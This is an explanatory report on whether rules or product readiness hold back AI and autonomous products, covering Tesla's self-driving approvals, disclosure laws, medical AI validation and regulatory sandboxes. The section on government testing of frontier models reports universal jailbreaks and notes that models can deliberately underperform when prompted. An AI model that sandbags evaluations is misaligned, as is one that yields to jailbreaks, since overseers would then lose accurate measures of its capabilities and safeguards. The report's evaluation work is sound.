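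Tesla's critics sometimes combine crash counts for products that an investigator should separate. According to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026), NHTSA had recorded eight Cybercab crashes by November 2026. Four involved driverless cars in Austin, and four involved versions with a steering wheel and a human supervisor. Only the driverless crashes bear on whether a car without a driver is ready.

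The much larger body of data on Tesla's customers has the same limitation, because any crash rate calculated from it measures the software and an attentive human together. In the first nine months of 2026, customers' cars had 950 crashes with driver assistance on in which airbags deployed, and city crashes of this kind had nearly tripled in a year. Owners also drove many more miles with the software, and a larger share of those miles were in cities.

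### What frontier AI developers must publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier AI models to disclose information about safety. New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will also require this. The EU's AI Act has disclosure requirements too, and developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025.

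| Rules | What the public sees | What only officials see |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer's safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model when it is released | Reports of serious safety incidents, and summaries of risks from models used inside the company |
| RAISE Act | A safety framework and information about released models, much as in California | Incident reports, due within 72 hours |
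| EU code | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where publishing them helps to deal with serious risks | The full framework, a detailed report on each model, and incident reports |

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each release report must give the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, and its intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. The AI Act requires every developer covered by its rules for general-purpose models to publish a summary of the data used in training.

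These disclosure rules don't require a developer to explain a delay. Developers must give the actual release date, but not the planned date or the date the model was finished. The report is due only at release, so a developer that holds back a model publishes nothing about it. SB 53 forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, but not false explanations for a late launch. Incident reports would not settle the matter either, because they are confidential and there is no count of uses to compare them with.

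The reports can still help when a model appears in one place before another. Suppose a developer releases a model in California on 1 March and in the EU on 1 June, and says that European rules caused the gap. The California report shows that the developer considered the model fit for release by 1 March, so the delay can't be explained by saying only that the model was unfinished. The investigator can check whether the March version supported the main European languages and had the same features as the June version. If it did not, unfinished work may have caused part of the delay.

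A developer that makes an important change to its safety framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. If a developer postpones a release and then raises the level of risk it will accept, its own safety rule may have been holding the model back. The published framework could show this even if the developer never mentioned it.

European officials hold more useful dates. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach 10^25 training operations, the level at which the AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk. A developer that signed the code must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release. The law does not require developers to publish either document. A developer that blames the office for a delay could publish the dates of both documents, along with any questions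 the office sent back.

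## Testing the product independently

Firms themselves collect most of the data they disclose, and only in places where they already operate. An outside test can show how the product performs on cases the firm did not pick. Four conditions make such a test independent. Someone other than the firm chooses the patients, roads or tasks, because a firm can leave out those its product handles badly. The testers use the version customers get and operate it themselves. They set the pass mark before they see the results. They may publish whatever they find without the firm's permission.

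The pass mark matters because a tester who tries enough measures will find one that makes the product look good by luck. Suppose a useless product has a 5% chance of passing on any single measure, and the measures are unrelated. If the firm tries 20 and reports only the best, its chance of reporting a pass is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

If the testers used the product properly, a failure is evidence that the version they tested has a capability limit. A pass shows readiness only for the conditions in the test. A car that passes on dry motorways may not be ready for snow, and a medical model that works in one hospital may do badly in another.

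### Epic's sepsis warning

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records to American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic had no FDA clearance for the model, but hundreds of hospitals adopted it anyway, so the rules did not hold the product back.

The first large external validation of Epic's sepsis model, meaning a test on data the developer did not choose, came from the University of Michigan. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues checked the model's scores for 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured accuracy by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score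 than one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. At the alert level they tested, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a later review, gives the same figures.

Epic objected that hospitals should tune the model to their own patients before using it, which the researchers had not done. The result also came from a single hospital system. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several external validations. A hospital could therefore get the performance Epic reported, but could not count on it.

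Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four American health systems. Each site had tuned the model before switching it on, which met Epic's earlier objection. The researchers used the model's real-time scores from 227,091 patient visits, 7,401 of which involved sepsis. To compare the sites, they calculated the score at which the model would catch 60% of each site's sepsis cases.

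| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic's own tests of this version had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the independent results supported the developer's claim. The first version scored only 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. But at least 74% of the patients whom the new version flagged did not have sepsis. Staff would have had to check between 24 and 69 alerts to find one patient who would meet the criteria for sepsis within four hours.

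The 60% figure is also generous. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored first-hour scores for patients with no blood count, which excluded people who already had sepsis by then. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of the cases there.

The right alert score varied from 14 to 37, and the researchers could identify it only after seeing the results. A hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's setting would have missed more cases. The share of alerts that are false also depends on how common sepsis is among the patients. Of every 1,000 patients at Michigan, about 41 had sepsis. The model flagged 25 of them, along with 163 of the others, so 13% of its flags were right. In a hospital where only 10 patients in 1,000 had sepsis, a model with the same error rates would flag six of them and 168 others, so about 3% of its flags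 would be right. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to validate the model itself.

### Mammograms and medical chatbots

The MASAI trial in Sweden met a stricter standard. Its researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with the help of AI or by the usual two radiologists. They decided beforehand that the AI-supported method would pass if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The data were consistent with a change ranging from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the method narrowly passed. Screening with AI also found a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%, with no more false alarms. This is good evidence that the software was ready for Swedish screening.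 It is weaker evidence for clinics where a single radiologist reads each scan, as is usual in the United States. Hospitals may also not adopt a product that does well in a trial, since they make little use of many tools that regulators have already cleared.

Test results for language models also depend on who is using them. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave ten medical scenarios, written by doctors, to 1,298 people in Britain. Some participants consulted one of three chatbots and the rest used whatever source they liked. The chatbots named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%. Those people also chose the right next step, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a GP, no more often than the other participants. Some chatbot users left out details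 that the chatbot needed, and others did not follow good advice.

Those chatbots date from 2024, and today's are much stronger, so the figures don't show how well current products perform. The gap between the two tests still matters, because a firm could truthfully say that its chatbot is right 95% of the time and that only the regulator is keeping it from patients. An investigator should then ask for a test with patients.

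*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Robert Korom and colleagues, reports a study of 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, in which an OpenAI model checked some clinicians' decisions. Clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, but the researchers found no significant difference in how patients later felt. OpenAI staff worked on the study with the company that runs the clinics, so it fails the first condition of independence. It is still better evidence for this use than an exam score, because the clinicians were treating their ordinary patients.

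### Tesla's campaign for European approval

In November 2025, Musk was asked why self-driving had taken so long to reach Europe and replied that "Europe is strangling itself with regulation" (Reeves, 2025, *Elon Musk rages at Europe 'strangling itself'*). The RDW was then about a year into its tests of Tesla's supervised system.

The RDW says it tested the system for more than 3,000 hours with its own equipment, on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and in extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres the system drove in Europe, and its own specialists reviewed Tesla's statistics. The approval lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but sensors check that their eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take over. The RDW also says the European and American versions are not comparable. Results from American roads, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence about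 the system Europeans would get.

This test was only partly independent by the four conditions. The RDW called it a "joint intensive testing programme". In October 2026 a Reuters investigation, which Claims Journal republished as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), drew on hundreds of pages of e-mails between Tesla and regulators in seven countries. The e-mails show that Tesla repeatedly tried to make the Dutch review less intensive and had some success in setting its terms.

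European carmakers have to pay for such reviews, which does little harm unless a carmaker can use the bill to get the work reduced. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* that in April 2025 Tesla called a €365,000 invoice for five months' work extremely high and said it would not pay until it received an hour-by-hour account. A week later, an employee of the RDW, the Dutch regulator, invited Tesla to suggest how the authority might reduce its effort. Tesla also argued that its own test reports should be enough, without an inspector travelling to witness the tests, and the RDW offered to watch some of them remotely.

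Five experts on regulation who read the e-mails for Reuters had concerns about the RDW's impartiality. The RDW replied that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of an assessment and does not compromise its independence. The e-mails are good evidence that Tesla influenced how the RDW tested the system, but not that the system would have failed a tougher review.

The RDW has refused to release its test results or explain how it measured safety, citing Tesla's trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*. In April the RDW said Tesla's system was "safer than other driver assistance systems", and in June "at least as safe as" them, without publishing data for either statement. The legal standard was equivalent safety, but outsiders can't tell what the RDW counted as equivalent.

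### What Tesla argued, and what other regulators disputed

Tesla told the other governments that the system saves lives. In April it sent them studies comparing its professional drivers, using the system, with ordinary owners driving manually. Seven traffic-safety researchers examined the work for Reuters and found that the professional drivers had covered too few miles to compare crash rates. Tesla had instead counted events such as honking, hard braking and sharp cornering. The researchers said that honking is a poor sign of danger and that the link between hard braking and crashes isn't well established. Trained drivers also know the system better than customers do. All seven said the work provided no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes.

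Tesla had also shown regulators its American safety statistics, which independent researchers called misleading marketing, according to Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026). NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reports that the RDW denied that Tesla had misled it and said it had not relied on those figures. Norway's road authority, which had seen the Dutch data, said they differed from what Tesla publishes. In September Tesla offered a new figure, 4.1 times fewer collisions than in manually driven Teslas across five European countries, according to Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote*. Like miles per takeover, this figure depends partly on how easy the roads were.

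Other regulators had narrower worries. A Swedish investigator was "quite surprised" that Tesla let the system break speed limits, and a Finnish official asked whether Tesla really meant to allow hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h, according to Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026). Regulators also asked whether the name Full Self-Driving misled buyers, and whether drivers could get round the features meant to stop phone use. But a Danish regulator wrote that the cars did very well in Copenhagen's rush hour, and Finland's agency said the system often made safer decisions than a human driver. In July France's transport minister said the country would not approve the system as it stood, because of speeding and weak checks on the driver's attention.

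An outside test supported the complaint about speed. *Tesla FSD épinglé par un test belge* (Tessier, 2026) reports that the system exceeded the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h sections that testers drove in Belgium, which had already approved it. Tesla let the system drive up to 50% above the limit, a design choice it could fix by changing a setting. The testers also found that the system often misread the limit, which is a shortfall in capability. A lower cap would not fix this, because a car that takes a 30 zone for a 50 zone will still drive too fast.

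Tesla cut the speed margin from 50% to 10%, and the RDW approved the change at the start of November, according to Afonso (2026) in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the margin now resets to zero whenever the driver starts the car, that drivers have to hold the wheel when driving above 130 km/h, and that inattentive drivers are warned sooner. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

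The EU committee is due to vote on 15 December 2026. Approval needs the votes of 15 countries that together represent 65% of the EU's population. France announced on 4 December that it will vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), and it has asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely on French roads. In October, Germany's transport minister supported fast approval, according to Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (2026). If both countries vote yes, along with the twelve that have already accepted the system, Tesla will need at most one more country, provided the 65% requirement is also met. If the vote fails, the national approvals will lapse after six months.

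### Was the dispute about performance or procedure?

The main objections were to the product's speed, its checks on the driver and its behaviour on ice. The French government dropped its opposition after Tesla changed the first two and France ran its own tests, which suggests that the objections were sincere. The approval rule did delay the launch, but without it Europeans would have got a car that could drive at 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone.

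Procedure also added some delay. The committee meets only every few months, so a change that the RDW approved in early November had to wait six weeks for a vote. Tesla might have shortened the process by offering the lower speed margin in spring, when Swedish officials first objected to speeding, though it isn't certain that governments would have voted sooner.

The secrecy Tesla had pressed for since late 2024 may also have delayed the company. If the RDW had published its methods and results, other countries could have checked them instead of raising the same questions again or testing the cars themselves.

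The road-safety group ETSC criticised the procedure from the other side, urging ministers not to accept the Dutch approval until someone other than the manufacturer had answered its questions in public. Its paper *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* argued that the vote will shape policy for every carmaker, because once the EU authorises an exemption, the Commission has to propose changing the general rules to match. Yet the committee meets behind closed doors. This is a fair complaint about how the EU makes rules, but it has no bearing on whether Tesla's system is safe.

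### Government tests of frontier models

The UK's AI Security Institute is one of two government bodies that test frontier AI models. It has tested more than 30 since November 2023 and published its first report on trends in December 2025. It measures how much a model could help with cyberattacks or with dangerous chemistry and biology, whether the model could copy itself across the internet, and how easily users can defeat its safeguards. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on many kinds of request, for every system it had tested. It also found that more capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards.

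The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It tests for similar risks, and companies have given it early access to models under voluntary agreements. In late 2024, under its former name, it published joint reports with the UK institute on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which the two institutes had tested before release. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI is independent of DeepSeek, but the Commerce Department also promotes American AI, so readers should check whether CAISI used the same tasks and settings for the American and Chinese models.

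These results rarely settle whether a model is ready and only a rule is holding it back. The institutes test mainly for danger, not for usefulness to customers. A high score on hacking tasks is evidence that a model is capable, but it is also a reason to delay it. The UK report gives combined trends for many models, so a reader can't look up the delayed model. Some models can also deliberately underperform when prompted to, so a low score for a dangerous skill is less informative than a high one. The institute had not caught any model doing this unprompted during testing.

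A published report on a single model is more useful. It can show that a working version existed by a certain date, which supports a claim that the model was finished. If the report describes weak safeguards, the developer may have held the model back to repair them, unless it released the same version elsewhere with the same weakness. The UK institute broke the safeguards of every system it tested, so a jailbreak alone can't explain why one model is late and another is on sale.

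A developer that blames a regulator could ask the institute to publish its test results, or could at least say when the testing took place and which version it supplied. Otherwise, nobody outside the firm can tell whether the tests found a problem.

### Checking a test that a firm cites

Before accepting a test as evidence that a product is ready, an investigator should find the full report and answer these questions:

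1. Who chose the cases, and could the developer have trained the product on them?
2. Did the testers use the version, settings and software that customers will get?
3. Did they fix the pass mark and the main measure before seeing the results?
4. Could they have published a failure?
5. Which cases did they leave out, and would the result survive if those counted as failures?
6. Did ordinary users operate the product, or did experts?
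7. Do the places and people in the test match those where the firm wants to launch?
8. Has the firm changed the product since?

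## Reading the results of sandboxes and exemptions

Unlike an outside test, which measures a product under the existing rules, a sandbox or an exemption lets a regulator relax a rule for a few firms and see what they do next. If a firm launches soon afterwards, the rule was probably holding it back. If the firm still doesn't launch, or launches and stays small, something else is holding it back.

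An investigator should find out how many firms applied, how the regulator chose among them, which rule it relaxed, if any, what it measured, how many products went on to ordinary use, and what stopped the rest. The rule is the first thing to look up, because many sandboxes offer advice and supervised testing without relaxing any rules.

### Britain's AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's medical device regulator, runs a sandbox of this sort for medical AI, called the AI Airlock. Developers test their products in workshops, on computers and in hospital settings, but doctors do not treat patients on the basis of the results. In the second round, "real-world testing" meant using retrospective or synthetic data. The MHRA said when it announced the first group that joining does not amount to approval. The Airlock therefore can't show whether a product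 would launch without a rule, but it can show what kind of problem a developer has.

About 40 developers applied for the pilot, which ended in March 2025. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), the agency shortlisted nine and chose five, favouring those that had data and a test environment ready. One became insolvent and four finished. The second round drew 51 applicants for seven places, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Of those applicants, 68% were still at the working prototype or pre-clinical testing stage, and 14% had a product on the market. Unclear law was at most one of several obstacles for most of them.

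The findings on the seven products fall into problems of law, of evidence and of engineering:

| Product | What the work found | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| PANProfiler, which reads bowel-cancer slides | Guidance did not make clear whether an improved version needed a new review | Law |
| Safe Summarisation, which drafts hospital discharge summaries | Developers had no formal way to get future updates approved in advance | Law |
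| Numan's weight-loss assistant | Features that were harmless one by one could together make it a medical device | Law |
| Eye2Gene, which detects genetic eye disease | Too few patients to tell whether a change in accuracy mattered | Evidence |
| DeepX AI, which sorts skin lesions | Little British data on some skin tones | Evidence |
| Octopath, which reads cancer slides | It found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, which made their counts a doubtful standard | Evidence |
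| TORTUS, which drafts notes of consultations | About 39% of real notes had signs of content outside its purpose, and 20% did with safeguards on | Engineering |

The developers of the first two products had a fair complaint. AI developers update their software often, and if every update needs a full review, they may leave a known fault in place. While the MHRA was writing its report, the government published draft regulations that would let developers agree planned changes in advance. The regulations would apply only to products that an outside certifier reviews, so they would not help PANProfiler.

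No such change in the law would solve the problem with TORTUS. Its developer could ask for approval of a wider purpose, such as suggesting diagnoses, but would then have to prove that the suggestions were safe. The tests also showed that a safeguard can work in the laboratory but achieve little in use. One safeguard, meant to stop people from manipulating the system, reduced out-of-scope content in virtual tests but made no significant difference to real notes, because real users weren't trying to manipulate it. A second safeguard, which removed invented content, worked in both settings.

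In the pilot, AutoMedica tested an assistant that answers medical questions. A baseline model invented content in 23 of 436 answers. When the assistant looked up its answers in official clinical guidelines, it invented none. By the rule of three, 436 answers without invented content are consistent with an error rate of up to 0.7%. The developer achieved this good result through an engineering change that did not require a new rule.

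These tests meet few of the conditions for independence. In the second round, the developers ran all the virtual and real-world tests and analysed the results themselves, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. In the pilot, the agency did not see the test data. It hired outside evaluators for both rounds, but they assessed the programme rather than the products. Participants liked the scheme, and their most consistent request was for clearer guidance from it. The Airlock now has three years of funding, and the agency opened a round for mental-health AI on 23 November 2026, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page.

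### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

State and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). In January 2026 Utah made an agreement with Doctronic, a health-technology company whose AI renews prescriptions. The state promised not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company as long as Doctronic kept to the contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

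The system can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed them. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Healthesystems describes a three-phase plan. Doctors check renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reach the pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. After that, they review only a monthly sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second phase, in which the company would sample 10% of cases.

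Fierce Healthcare also reports the results of the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved 97%. The doctors thought 31% of the system's refusals were too cautious.

Out of 1,000 requests, the system would recommend renewing about 720. The first doctor would agree with 655 of those recommendations, and neither doctor would approve about 22 of them. The system would refer the other 280 requests to a doctor, including 87 that the reviewers would have readily renewed.

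All the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the sample was small. The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool can safely work independently. A doctor handling a refill request can notice that a patient is getting worse, and a comparison of two decisions based on the same information would miss that.

In Utah's second prescription pilot, with a company named Legion, reviewers must agree with Legion's system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fail that test. But the pass mark may be unreasonable. In its slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, the state reported that doctors agreed with Doctronic's system as often as they agreed with each other. If two doctors agree only about nine times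 in ten, even a perfect system could not reach 98% with a single reviewer. If Legion fails for that reason, it will have a good case against the evidence requirement.

The safety record is thin so far. Three months into the trial, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Even if none of the 250 patients in the first phase is seriously harmed, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm will be 1.2%. A doctor also authorised each renewal, so the record partly reflects the doctors' judgment.

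For the same reason, the trial has not yet shown much about the rule. Doctronic launched when the state waived its laws, which suggests that they had been holding it back. But those laws chiefly prevent renewal without a doctor, and after seven months the trial was still in its first phase. The plan allowed 250 patients in that phase, or about 36 a month over those seven months. Weak demand, slow recruitment or the state's caution could explain that pace, and the monthly counts of requests that Doctronic sends the state would help to show which it was. Without an extension, the 12-month agreement will end in January 2027, perhaps before the system has renewed anything without a doctor's approval.

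The state has changed the trial in response to criticism. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the trial began, and urged the state to suspend the trial. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) refused, saying that a doctor was reviewing every decision. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* had pointed out that the state planned no independent evaluation. The state has since started one, tightened the requirements on patients' health records and removed one drug from the list. By October the state had four such pilots, and two large health systems had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

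### Exemptions for vehicles without steering wheels

A carmaker that wants to leave out the steering wheel and pedals can ask NHTSA for an exemption under Part 555, the regulation that governs these requests. Federal law limits each exemption to 2,500 vehicles in any 12-month period. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would eventually have raised the limit to 100,000, but it never became law. WardsAuto still reported a limit of 2,500 in its coverage of the Cybercab inquiry.

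Some reviews used to take years, and NHTSA has tried to decide faster. In 2025 its chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, wrote that the agency expected to decide most requests "within months rather than years", according to Transport Topics.

| Vehicle | Application | Result | Vehicles allowed | Vehicles on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors' Cruise AV | January 2018 | GM withdrew it in 2020 without a decision | None | None under an exemption |
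| Nuro's R2 delivery vehicle | October 2018 | Granted in February 2020 | 5,000 over two years | A small fleet |
| General Motors' Cruise Origin | February 2022 | GM withdrew it in 2024 without a decision | None | None under an exemption |
| Zoox's robotaxi | After NHTSA's inquiry of 2023 | Granted by August 2026 | 2,500 over two years | About 50 in Las Vegas |

Nuro waited 16 months for its exemption, then deployed far fewer vehicles than the exemption's cap allowed. In 2023 it postponed volume production of the R2's successor to save money. The review may have delayed Nuro at the start, but the cap did not keep its fleet small.

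General Motors had a better reason to complain about waiting. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mary Barra, told shareholders that Cruise would drop the Origin and use the next Chevrolet Bolt instead. She said the switch would end the regulatory uncertainty over the Origin's unusual design, and that the Bolt would cost much less to make. By then NHTSA had gone more than two years without deciding on the Origin's exemption request. But Cruise had also lost its California permits after the October 2023 crash, so it had little use for thousands of new cars.

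The switch to the Bolt was a good test of the complaint, because a car with a steering wheel needs no exemption. In December 2024, before the new Bolt had carried any paying passengers for Cruise, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. Because GM abandoned the service after it no longer needed an exemption, the need for one could not have been the main obstacle.

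Zoox first tried to operate without an exemption by certifying in July 2022 that its robotaxi met federal safety standards. NHTSA opened an inquiry in March 2023 and asked what process and data supported the claim. Zoox eventually sought an exemption and agreed to stop saying that the vehicle complied, according to Gear Live (2026). The lack of an exemption had delayed its paid rides in Las Vegas, but the cap on vehicle numbers was not limiting it, because its roughly 50 cars there were 2% of the number NHTSA allowed.

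Tesla certified the Cybercab itself, without asking for an exemption, and began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation the next day (Condon, *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*, 2026). It covers about 1,000 cars (Outlook Business, *US regulator NHTSA has opened an investigation into about 1,000 Tesla Cybercab*). The agency wants to know whether Tesla decided that some standards don't apply to a car without a driver's controls (Axios, *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken*, 2026).

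Tesla has some grounds for confidence. NHTSA proposed new standards in late June, though it had not adopted them by September. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) argued that the fine print of the Zoox decision helped Tesla's case. But Zoox had made the same claim about its own car and had to give it up.

Whoever turns out to be right, the standards did not determine when Tesla launched in Austin, because it went ahead without an exemption. They may still limit what comes next. If NHTSA rejects the certification, Tesla could face a recall and fines, and might have to apply for an exemption after all. The exemption cap of 2,500 cars would cover the 1,000 or so under investigation, but only about 0.1% of the two million or more Cybercabs a year that Musk said in 2024 he planned to build. Raising the cap would help a firm that could fill it far more than a faster review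 would. Tesla could not yet fill it, since its whole driverless fleet averaged roughly 150 cars in the late summer.

### Britain's financial sandbox

More than fifty countries have set up sandboxes for financial technology. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first in 2016, and economists have studied it more closely than any other. The FCA can grant a firm an authorisation limited to the test, give guidance on how a rule applies to the firm, or waive one of its own rules. It also assigns each firm a case officer.

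*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) uses firms' different entry dates to estimate the effect of joining a sandbox. After joining, firms raised 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any capital increased by 50%, for example from 10% to 15%. They were also more likely to survive and took out more patents.

The finding is a good reason to open a sandbox, but it doesn't show that a rule had been keeping a firm's product off the market. VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding* explains that young financial firms struggle to raise money partly because investors can't judge their products and partly because investors don't know how regulators will treat them. Admission to a sandbox helps with both problems. Investors may treat it as a sign of quality even if the FCA has waived nothing. The case officer may also have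 improved the product or the application. A firm can also raise money without ever launching its product.

An investigator could separate these effects by comparing firms that received a waiver with firms that received only advice. If both groups launched equally quickly, the rules the FCA waived were probably not holding firms back. The advice may still have helped, in which case the firms' real complaint was uncertainty about the law.

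*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found that the scheme also had benefits beyond the firms that took part. If a sandbox helps firms that never joined it, perhaps because the regulator publishes what it learns, the gap between members and outsiders understates its total effect.

Selection biases the results in the other direction. The FCA received 69 applications for its first group, accepted 24 and tested 18. It later reported that around 90% of the firms that finished testing had moved towards a wider launch, which is about 16 firms, or 23% of those that applied. The FCA had chosen firms that were ready to test and had a new product that seemed good for consumers, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of how the rejected firms would have done with the same help. The US government's drone pilot programme was more selective, accepting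 ten of 149 applicants in 2018.

The size of the bias depends on why the regulator turned firms down. Suppose that 100 firms apply and 30 have a finished product. The regulator admits 20 of those 30 and relaxes a rule, and 18 launch. The rule was blocking at least those 18 firms, and perhaps 27 if the other 10 with finished products would have launched at the same rate. The remaining 70 had nothing to launch. A lobbyist could still cite the 18 launches out of 20 to say that the rule was blocking 90% of the industry. It matters to a legislator both that the rule is keeping some finished products off the market now and that repealing it would bring far fewer launches than the 90% suggests.

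### Sandboxes in the EU and in US states

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, originally by 2 August 2026. EU governments backed a postponement in March 2026, so there is not yet much to read in many countries. Spain started early, choosing 12 high-risk AI systems in 2025 and publishing a set of compliance guides at the end of that year.

These sandboxes relax the rules less than their name suggests. A firm that follows the agreed plan in good faith won't be fined under the Act for what happens in the sandbox, but it stays liable for any harm, and the Act's requirements still apply when it launches its product. The sandboxes therefore mainly test the complaint that firms can't tell what the law requires.

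American states have gone further in setting rules aside. Utah opened its AI office in July 2024 and made an earlier agreement with ElizaChat, a mental-health chatbot firm, according to Government Technology. It has been considering about 40 more healthcare proposals. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, firms can test AI systems for up to 36 months without some of the licences the state would otherwise require. Wyoming has a similar scheme, according to Fierce Healthcare, and Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. But a state can waive only its own law, so a product that works well under a state waiver may still face a federal rule. Doctronic, for example, also depends on the FDA continuing not to intervene.

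Firms that fail in a sandbox have little reason to publicise it, and the rules often let them keep quiet. Under the EU's AI Act, the authority writes an exit report for each participant, but the public sees it only if both the firm and the authority agree. Suppose 20 firms finish a sandbox and eight of them launch. If the reports of all eight are published, but only three of the others are, a reader will see eight launches in 11 reports, a success rate of 73%, when the true rate is 40%. The authority can correct this without revealing trade secrets by publishing how many firms entered, how many left early and how many later launched.

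## Looking for causes other than rules and technology

Most firms in a sandbox have yet to launch their products. American makers of medical AI are further along, and their experience shows that doctors may hardly use a product even after the regulator has approved it. The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries when it was updated on 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a software firm. The list had 1,451 entries the year before, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The count is approximate because the FDA finds these devices by searching its public summaries for AI terms. Devices whose summaries come out late are added in a later update, according to the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*.

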